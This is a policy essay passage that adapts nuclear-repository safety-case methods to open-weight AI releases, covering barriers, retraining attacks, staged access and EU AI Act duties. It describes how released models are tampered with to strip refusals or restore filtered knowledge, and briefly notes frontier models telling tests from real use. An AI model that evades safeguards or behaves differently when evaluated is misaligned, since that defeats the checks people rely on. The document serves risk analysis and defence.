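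Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh these factors holistically and give no formula for doing so. OpenAI also used the word "holistic" when METR asked for its criteria. The framework refers to a companion document for the specific outcomes that would make a model red, but a developer still has to decide whether test results show that a model could cause them, and outsiders would find that decision as hard to check as OpenAI's.

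Under the framework, developers should periodically review whether the threshold needs to change, because small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases. But the amount of testing depends on how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. That rule made more sense when the best closed models were below the danger threshold, as OpenAI judged o3 to be. If the best closed model is far above that threshold, an open model can be much less capable and still be dangerous.

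## Repository methods that carry over to released AI models

Outsiders could not fully check the criteria OpenAI and Z.AI used to approve their own releases. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that AI developers write safety cases, as nuclear operators do, so that others can examine the whole argument. Repository operators have decades of practice in arguing that a site will be safe once nobody controls it, which is the part of a safety case that matters most for published weights.

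### AI safety cases and their critics

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model reliably behaves well, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a document that gives the conditions under which the system is supposed to be safe, the level of safety claimed, the arguments and the evidence. An independent party reviews the document before anyone decides on the release.

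For an open-weight release, only the argument from inability, that the model cannot help cause a catastrophe, is much use. Users can switch off outside controls and retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly, and an adviser's opinion that the model is safe still needs evidence behind it. Clymer and colleagues designed the inability argument for a model without restrictions, and they give an open release as their example. Testers acting as attackers list ways to cause a catastrophe, choose tasks that anyone attempting one would have to complete, and train the model on those tasks. If it still fails, the developer can argue that it could not help with a real catastrophe. This works only if the testers are about as inventive as the model's later users, which Clymer and colleagues admit is hard to justify.

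Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision somebody has already made.

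Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and ask whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all. A safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety. Buhl and colleagues had already conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry. This objection also applies to repositories, and is a reason to examine particular methods instead of adopting the whole format on trust.

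The criticism by Feakins and colleagues matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the most durable safeguards have to be in place before training starts. But developers can follow only half of their advice, because once the weights are public, nobody can maintain the system until its retirement. A repository operator faces the same situation after closure, so a repository is a closer precedent than an aircraft.

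That comparison is an inference. Buhl et al. and Feakins et al. refer to the nuclear industry in general, but neither works through the methods of a repository safety case. The release described next, including its targets and probabilities, is hypothetical and illustrates how those methods might apply.

### Assuming from the start that control is lost

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a language model that is good at biology. The developer wants to prevent the model from enabling a novice to make a biological weapon.

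A developer following repository practice would first exclude every safeguard that needs supervision from its safety case. Finnish rules let a repository's safety case assume control of the site for at most 200 years, and American rules for at most 100, but a developer loses control of a model's weights as soon as they are published.

Tse and colleagues did a similar exercise, though without reference to repositories. They went through an existing framework for managing AI risks and identified measures that depend on the developer keeping control. These included identity checks on users, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where it runs.

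There is good evidence for assuming the worst about control over released models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

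The developer in the example can still rely on four barriers. The model lacks certain knowledge because the developer filtered its training data. It resists retraining that would restore the knowledge. It is not capable enough to guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. There are also defences outside the model, such as DNA synthesis companies that refuse suspicious orders.

In repository terms, the last of these is institutional control, because it lasts only as long as companies keep screening. The IAEA does not allow a deep repository's safety to depend on institutional control, so a developer following its rule would calculate the risk with and without such controls and have to show that the release was acceptable without them. That requirement is probably too strict for some models, but the two results would still show how much the safety of the release depends on other people's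 vigilance.

A developer who assumes that control of a model will be lost still has to make assumptions about who will use it. If the developer assumes an attacker who could train an equally good model from scratch, the release will appear to add no risk. Excessive pessimism can therefore mislead in a safety case for a model, as it can in one for a repository.

### A target for each barrier

STUK criticised Posiva because most of its performance targets lacked measurable criteria. To avoid the same fault, the model's developer would state what each barrier should do and how anyone could tell that it was failing.

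| Barrier | Safety function | Illustrative performance target |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Keep the model ignorant of how to make dangerous agents | Scores at most 30% on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25% |
| Resistance to retraining | Make the missing knowledge expensive to restore | Still scores at most 30% after testers spend $1 million on retraining |
| Limited capability | Keep the model from solving a novice's laboratory problems | Even after retraining, scores at least 6 points below experts on unpublished problems |
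| Defences in the world | Keep the attacker from obtaining materials | DNA companies refuse at least 90% of disguised test orders |

Casper and colleagues write that enough retraining on enough data undoes any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make retraining sufficiently burdensome. The target is therefore the amount of effort that retraining takes. SKB's claim that copper corrodes slowly enough has a similar form.

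The evidence so far falls well short of this target. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood retraining that would cost less than $20 in computing. Other methods add resistance by further training a finished model, and Özcan and colleagues describe these as promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

A target also needs a margin, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. A sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompts and supporting software, and for further training with 10 per cent of the original computing. For gpt-oss-120b, this further training would take about 210,000 chip-hours, or $420,000 at $2 an hour. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, who could exceed this margin on the first day. Buhl and colleagues would require a new safety case once the margin is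 used up. That makes sense for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw if the new case fails. An open-weight developer can't withdraw its model, so it needs a margin that lasts as long as people may use the weights.

Some of the other targets are easier to test properly. If the model's true score on laboratory problems is about 30 per cent, roughly 900 questions would reduce the statistical uncertainty to 3 points either way. With OpenAI's 52 questions, the uncertainty is about 12 points either way, twice the gap that the target requires.

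For AI models, the method is weakest in the link between the target and the safety function. Engineers understand why clay with a certain swelling pressure keeps a canister in place, but nobody knows which test score separates a harmless model from one that could help a novice make a weapon. Casper and colleagues note that no theory yet predicts which abilities a model will develop from its training data, so even if a filter removed every document on a list, the model might still infer what they contained.

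According to Casper and colleagues, removing an entire field of science from the training data seems to leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, but removing a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity does not. The filter used for *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. A mistake in a filter may appear only at the end of a long training run, and the developer then has to start the run again. The developer therefore has to set the target for missing knowledge before training, as Feakins and colleagues would want.

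### Scenarios in which a barrier disappears

Repository assessors begin with a catalogue of features, events and processes. A developer could likewise begin with Tse and colleagues' list of ways to alter a model. Besides retraining a model, people can edit or delete parts of it, compress it, merge it with another model, insert hidden triggers, or use its answers to train a different model.

In the base scenario, someone removes the model's refusals within days and shares the modified model, while the four barriers meet their targets. The developer treats the loss of refusals as certain, much as Posiva assumed a defective canister from the start.

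The variant scenarios cover barriers that perform worse than intended. Users might make up for facts the model never learned by pasting them into their prompts. Better software might raise the model's laboratory score almost to the level of experts. Somebody could also accidentally weaken a safeguard by retraining the model on ordinary, harmless data.

In one possible disturbance scenario, a well-funded group restores all the missing knowledge and publishes the altered model. In another, a large DNA synthesis company stops screening orders. The developer should state the probability and the consequences of these unlikely events separately, whereas Posiva's expected dose for drilling combined the two.

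The developer would then assume that each barrier is absent, without having to explain why. SKB did this for the copper and the clay. To remove the barrier of missing knowledge, the developer could train the model further on the documents it had filtered out, then test whether the model can guide a novice. If it still cannot, the release does not depend on the filter. Otherwise, the test shows how much the filter has to achieve.

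AI developers have begun to run one such case. OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss before testing it, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar test of the company's models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company trained versions that comply with harmful requests and, by its own account, found that they gave no help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models give. SKB compared the doses from a repository without copper with a fixed limit, but Thinking Machines compared its altered models with other models that might be dangerous themselves.

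Removing a barrier completely is also much harder in a model than in a calculation. SKB can set the copper thickness to zero, but a developer has to train the barrier out of the model and hope to have found the best method. Tse and colleagues say that simulated attacks give a tighter upper bound on what a model could do for an attacker. That seems too strong, because a failed attack shows only that one method did not work, and a better one may exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious, stating that it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

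### When one act of retraining defeats several barriers

The developer would want more than one kind of evidence that the model cannot help a novice, such as results from attacks on the model, records of its training data, and a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. According to *Deep Ignorance*, several researchers have argued that a model which withstands many different attacks probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour.

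Retraining tests and data records would fail for different reasons. A weak team of attackers would make the test results misleading but would not affect the data records, which are misleading if the filter missed something. Ten different tests by the same team would add much less than the records, because all of them depend on how good that team is at retraining. The history of earlier open models could serve as a natural analogue, but a poor one, because it covers only a few years and the earlier models were mostly less capable.

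The barriers need the same scrutiny as the arguments. Suppose that over ten years each of the three barriers inside the model has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and the defences in the world have a 10 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0008

or 0.08 per cent. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 per cent as a possible limit for the risk of catastrophe during the period a safety case covers. Even if the failure of all four barriers always led to a catastrophe, which is pessimistic, the release would pass.

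But a group that retrains the model on biology papers could defeat all three inner barriers at once. If it succeeds, it has overcome the resistance to retraining and restored the missing knowledge, and the extra practice may also have made the model better at laboratory problems. The earlier formula for arguments that share an assumption applies here too, with c as the chance of such an event and x as the chance that any one barrier fails when it does not happen:

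chance that all three inner barriers fail = c + (1 − c) × x³

For a fair comparison, each barrier must still have a 20 per cent chance of failing overall, so x has to satisfy c + (1 − c) × x = 0.2. The result then depends only on how much of that 20 per cent comes from the shared event.

| Share of each barrier's failures due to one act of retraining | All three inner barriers fail | All four barriers fail |
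|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| A quarter | 5.4% | 0.54% |
| Half | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| All | 20% | 2.0% |

If half the failures are shared, the combined risk is almost 13 times as high as with independent barriers, and ten times the limit. Examining the barriers one at a time would not reveal this, because each has a 20 per cent chance of failure in every row. Only a test in which one attacker works against all the barriers together could reveal the difference.

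In the same calculation, better DNA screening would reduce the combined risk more than another safeguard inside the model. With half the failures shared, a fourth inner safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance that all the inner barriers fail only from 10.1 to 10.0 per cent. Halving the failure rate of DNA screening would halve the combined risk. However, screening may not be fully independent either, because a restored model could tell its user how to disguise an order. If that raised the chance of getting past screening after the shared event from 10 to 30 per cent, the combined risk would be about 3 per cent.

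*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports building safeguards into models, but only as one layer of protection among several, because retraining can remove them cheaply. It also includes watermarks as a layer. These are hidden marks that link a text or image to the model that made it. But someone with the weights can often remove both the watermark and the model's refusals, so these two layers together protect less than two independent layers would.

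SKB models the linked barriers at Forsmark together at each deposition hole. Developers would need to do something similar, testing attacks that start from one cause and tracing that cause through every barrier it could affect. No published safety case for an open model appears to include such an analysis.

### Staged access as the counterpart of stepwise licensing

Developers can widen access to a model in steps, much as Finland licensed Posiva's repository. Thinking Machines compares stepwise access to the private warning software companies get before a researcher publishes a security flaw. The comparison with repository licensing is again an inference.

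Thinking Machines outlines a scheme in which selected defenders first use the model through the company's servers and repair the weaknesses it finds. Vetted defenders may then retrain it on those servers. Selected safety researchers get direct access to its inner workings, and the public can use a monitored version before the weights are published. Early use shows what the unaltered model can do. Retraining shows how much its abilities grow, while the company can still monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a retraining service, so it has a commercial interest in recommending the retraining stage.

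The number of users limits what a stage can reveal. If one user in 10,000 would discover a certain dangerous use, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while a trial with 100,000 almost certainly includes several. But vetting removes the people most likely to misuse the model, and others may avoid an account they know is monitored. A trial that reveals no dangerous use is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the number of users suggests.

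Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how short the stages can be. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.AI also said its models had found more than 1,000 serious flaws in other people's software. Fixing that many in two weeks would mean over 70 fixes a day, although some of the work may have started earlier. Users would still have to install the fixes.

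Two weeks could be enough if the developer had said in advance what would stop the release. Thinking Machines says that its stages need not end in publication, but it doesn't specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stopping. Without such criteria, staged access only delays release. Posiva, by contrast, could not proceed until STUK was satisfied.

Outside review could take place between the stages, where reviewers could recommend more than OpenAI's limit of 14 working days allowed. Governments already do some independent recalculation. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that the open model GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model released in February 2026, and that it would help develop attacks despite its safeguards. Such findings are most useful before the weights are public.

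STUK's consultants could not have found a missing scenario, because they started from Posiva's own cases. A second team testing a model should therefore get the weights and the definition of unacceptable harm, and choose its own attacks. It also needs to test the exact weights the developer intends to publish. The retraining-service stage cannot show what happens when users merge the model with another or delete parts of it, because the service does not allow those changes.

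Some uses of a model will emerge only after full release, such as how people use it with private data, with tools that do not exist yet, or with models that other companies publish later, and even then the developer may not find out about them. Posiva can still retrieve its first canisters, but a developer has to learn most of what it can in the stages before publication. The most informative stage is probably the one in which outsiders try to break every barrier at once.

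## Where sealed waste and released models differ

Engineers developed repository methods for copper, clay and radioactive decay, and a language model contains none of these. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, finds that they use the comparison for several purposes that do not require the two to be alike. Differences can make the comparison more informative. For repositories, it helps to ask which methods rely on a feature that models lack. SKB did not need half-lives to pose a scenario in which the copper was missing, but it needed them to calculate a dose for the year 50,000.

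### A hazard that does not decay

Anyone who knows what went into a canister can calculate how much plutonium-239 it will contain in 10,000 years. A model's weights do not change either, but what people can do with them changes. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training, or more steps of reasoning, can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. They call this hidden ability a "capability overhang" and say that researchers understand it poorly for open models.

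Computing also gets cheaper, which weakens any safeguard that works by being expensive to remove. Suppose it costs C today to restore a model's missing knowledge, an attacker can spend B, and the cost halves every h years. The safeguard then holds for

h × log₂(C ÷ B) years

Radioactive waste becomes less hazardous as it decays, whereas a released model's tamper resistance may weaken over time. If restoring the knowledge removed from a model costs $1 million and that cost halves every year, an attacker with $10,000 could afford it after about 6.6 years. Making the safeguard ten times as expensive to defeat would add only 3.3 years. The halving time is invented, and the estimate is optimistic because a richer group could restore the knowledge earlier and share the result.

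Repository assessors already deal with rising risk. Spent fuel becomes less radioactive over time, but the calculated dose can keep rising for a very long time as the barriers fail. In DOE's calculations for Yucca Mountain, the average dose peaked about ten times higher over a million years than over the first 10,000. The comparison with released models is weaker in another respect, because a repository has a known inventory. Even if every barrier failed, no more plutonium could escape than the canisters held, whereas nobody can list everything that people might get a model to do.

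The hazard from a model can also fall as defences improve. If defenders use an open model to find and repair flaws in software, attackers can no longer exploit those flaws. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. A developer would therefore need a separate forecast for each kind of harm, and would have much less to base it on than a repository operator, who can use known half-lives.

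### Intruders who know what they are looking for

Repository rules leave out people who dig for the waste on purpose, but for a released model such people are the main concern. A driller at WIPP hits the waste by chance, so DOE can estimate from past drilling how often this will happen. An attacker keeps looking for a weak point. Suppose there are 50 ways to retrain a model, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of restoring its dangerous knowledge. An attacker who tries all 50 has a 64 per cent chance of success.

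Any part of a safety case that multiplies harm by a probability is much weaker for released models. Posiva calculated a low expected dose from drilling because it estimated that people would rarely hit a canister. No record of past behaviour could support a similar estimate for attackers who adapt to each new safeguard. The "what if" cases are affected much less, since they need no probability.

EPA left out deliberate intrusion because a repository's site, design and warnings could do little to prevent it. A model's developer can make deliberate misuse harder, for example by filtering the training data, so by the same reasoning the developer should analyse such misuse.

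An adversary also makes it harder to publish the safety case. SKB can describe a weak fracture at Forsmark without making the rock fail any sooner, but a developer who describes an attack that almost worked gives attackers a place to start. Developers would have to share some of the evidence with reviewers in confidence, and everyone else would have to trust those reviewers.

Nuclear authorities rely on passive barriers such as copper and clay to guard against accidents, and on continuing institutions to prevent diversion of the fuel. This is why inspectors will go on accounting for the fuel at Olkiluoto after closure. A developer who adopts only the idea of passive safety leaves out the part of repository practice meant to stop deliberate misuse.

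*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states pursue non-proliferation by tracking advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft, and encouraging AI companies to detect and block malicious use. Publishing the weights makes theft unnecessary and lets users switch off the blocking. Chip controls could still hinder some attackers, since the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to run and retrain. They would not hinder an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which needed less than $20 of computing.

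### Isolation and spread

A repository protects people partly by keeping its contents in one place. A released model has no safety function equivalent to this isolation, because developers publish weights in order to spread them. At most, a developer can try to ensure that no copy has a particular ability.

SKB's safety case covers about 6,000 canisters in one body of rock, whereas people soon modify a tested AI model into many untested versions. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model, for less than $200. Such modification is a strong objection to testing only whether the released version refuses dangerous requests, but a weaker objection to tests like OpenAI's, which examine some of the worst modified versions in advance.

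Spent fuel also exists whether or not anyone builds a repository, and leaving it in pools and casks has its own risks. A developer can always keep a model unpublished, and Özcan and colleagues conclude that it must if it cannot release the model safely. The case for caution is therefore stronger for models than for waste.

Publishing a model has benefits that burying waste does not. Tse and colleagues mention benefits to organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own premises, speakers of languages that large companies neglect, and researchers who need to examine a model's inner workings. A repository's dose limit stays the same however useful the repository is. If regulators applied a similar limit to models, they would ignore these benefits. A safety case can still establish how large the risk is, but somebody then has to decide whether the benefits justify it.

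### Retrieval and recall

The waste in Asse II might be retrieved, at a cost of billions of euros, but nobody can retrieve a model's weights once they are published. This difference has a limited effect on the written safety case, because a repository's safety case is not allowed to rely on retrieval either. The safety cases for a repository and a released model both have to show that leaving everything where it is would be safe enough.

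Posiva can apply what it learns from mistakes while it is still filling its repository. If its first update reveals a fault in the clay, it can still use better clay for more than four fifths of its canisters without retrieving any. A developer publishes the whole model at once, so discovering a fault after release could improve only its next model.

Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out after release to be unacceptably dangerous, everyone around it has to respond. Hosting platforms can remove it, which makes it harder for casual users to find, but altered copies are difficult to locate. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face, the main hosting platform, would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. They also report that watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes to a model, such as compression or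 retraining. These measures may slow the spread of a dangerous model, but a developer could not reasonably count them as a barrier.

### Evidence without a theory

Diffusion through clay follows an equation that scientists have tested for more than a century, and Oklo shows where plutonium went over a much longer time. Nothing comparable predicts what people can make an AI model do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear engineering, where engineers design a system to a specification. AI developers find out what a model can do after they train it. Many of their tests also have no agreed right answer, so they often argue only that a model is no worse than an existing system.

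The lack of theory probably weakens performance assessment more than any other difference. A developer who has tested an attack of 10,000 training steps has no equation for calculating what one of ten million would achieve. Even for attacks of modest size, results have not held up well. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of safeguards often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attacked the safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are a good reason to have safeguards attacked by people who did not design them.

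DOE misjudged how water moves through Yucca Mountain even though the physics was known. Knowing the physics did help hydrologists correct the mistake, because they could work out what each conceptual model implied and look for evidence against it. AI researchers have to rely more on experiments, but their experiments have some advantages. A team can attack thousands of exact copies of a model and lose nothing by ruining them, whereas there is only one Yucca Mountain, and drilling alters it. A retraining attack in a test is also the same act as a real one, while no one can observe copper corroding in a laboratory for 100,000 years.

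These advantages apply only to attacks that somebody has thought of and has the resources to try. Tse and colleagues also warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A test may therefore underestimate what a model can do, whereas copper corrodes in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Developers also get evidence from earlier releases within months. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) reports that open models already play a part in many cases of misuse. Before publishing a new model, a developer can compare its forecasts for the previous one with what people did with it. A repository operator cannot make this comparison for the period after closure.

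This record is most useful for common harms, such as synthetic abuse images, and weak for rare catastrophes. If n similar models have each been public for a year without a catastrophe, the highest yearly chance per model that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 models, this is about 14 per cent. Supporting a figure of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 models, all as capable as the new one. Such a record would come too late to use for the decision.

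### Decades of review and weeks of checks

STUK and its experts spent more than 250 person-years on Olkiluoto, whereas OpenAI allowed 14 working days for changes to its tests and Z.AI delayed its weights by two weeks. Reactor owners in Finland and Sweden also pay into state-controlled funds while their reactors run, so the money for disposal is available even if a company fails. Open-weight developers have no comparable fund for harm their models may cause later.

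OpenAI's tests were still unusually thorough for an open model. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six described some selection of training data for safety, but only the documentation for gpt-oss described tests in which the developer tried to retrain the model for harmful uses. None of the documentation mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have taken such steps without reporting them, but outsiders cannot count steps that were not reported.

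STUK spent twenty-six years following one company through several safety cases. An AI model may be obsolete in two years, too soon for a review that long, but a regulator could follow a developer's methods in the same way and apply what it learned to each new model.

This difference weakens the precedent least, because governments and companies could change it. But for now, a safety case for a model deserves less trust than an equally well-written one for a repository. Bengio and colleagues think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before they will adopt those methods.

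### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union has made some checks compulsory through its AI Act. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. An open licence normally exempts a developer from some of the documentation duties, but *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant article, shows that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says explicitly that the additional duties cover open-source models. Their developers must

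- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against cyber attacks.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states that these duties apply from 2 August 2025. The testing clause in *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, does not specify that developers must retrain a model as an attacker would. The phrase "state of the art" arguably now implies such retraining for open-weight models, since OpenAI and others have done it. The duty to protect the model against cyber attacks achieves little once anyone can download it.

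The Commission can also check a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Article 93 powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. A developer could obey a recall by taking down its own download page, but copies elsewhere would remain. The Act does not require a licence before release, so the Commission cannot make a developer wait for one, as STUK can with Posiva.

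The Act may not cover every model that matters. Toh and Jain explain that it presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its impact is equivalent. But Toh and Jain note that the link between computing and capability shifts as training methods become more efficient, so increasingly capable models could fall below a fixed threshold.

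The definition of systemic risk also changes as the technology advances. The European Commission ties it to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact. By contrast, a repository's dose limit applies to the same waste for up to a million years. An open model could stop being among the most advanced even as better tools made it more dangerous. Its legal status would then depend on whether the Commission judged its impact equivalent.

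People who alter an open model can take on duties of their own if they significantly change its capabilities or its systemic risk. That may work for a company with an address in Europe, but an anonymous group that removes the safeguards is unlikely to notify the Commission.

### A claim with an end date

A developer cannot say what attackers will be able to do with its model in 20 years, but it could make a more modest claim, such as that the model will be safe enough for three years. The whole period of concern may last only years, which is much easier to think about than 10,000 years. Lee and colleagues propose safety cases that developers keep updating with new test results and data from use. This solves much of the problem for a closed model, because the company can withdraw the model if it can no longer renew the claim. Copies of an open model remain in use after the claim expires, so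 renewal only postpones the problem unless the danger has passed by then.

The danger may have passed if defences have improved enough. The model's obsolescence is a worse reason to let the claim lapse, because if attackers have switched to a more capable open model, the danger now comes from that model. As with marginal risk, every three-year claim could then turn out to be true while the total risk kept rising.

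An end date is more useful as a deadline for everyone else. In the earlier example, an attacker with $10,000 could restore the missing knowledge after 6.6 years. If the developer published that estimate, governments would know roughly how long they had to improve DNA screening. A released model's barriers have to work from the first day, and institutions have to take over as the barriers weaken. The order is reversed in a repository, where institutional control may help for the first century or two and the barriers then have to work alone. The IAEA would not accept a deep repository that came to depend on guards. A developer can meet the same standard only by withholding any model that is likely to stay dangerous longer than its barriers will last.
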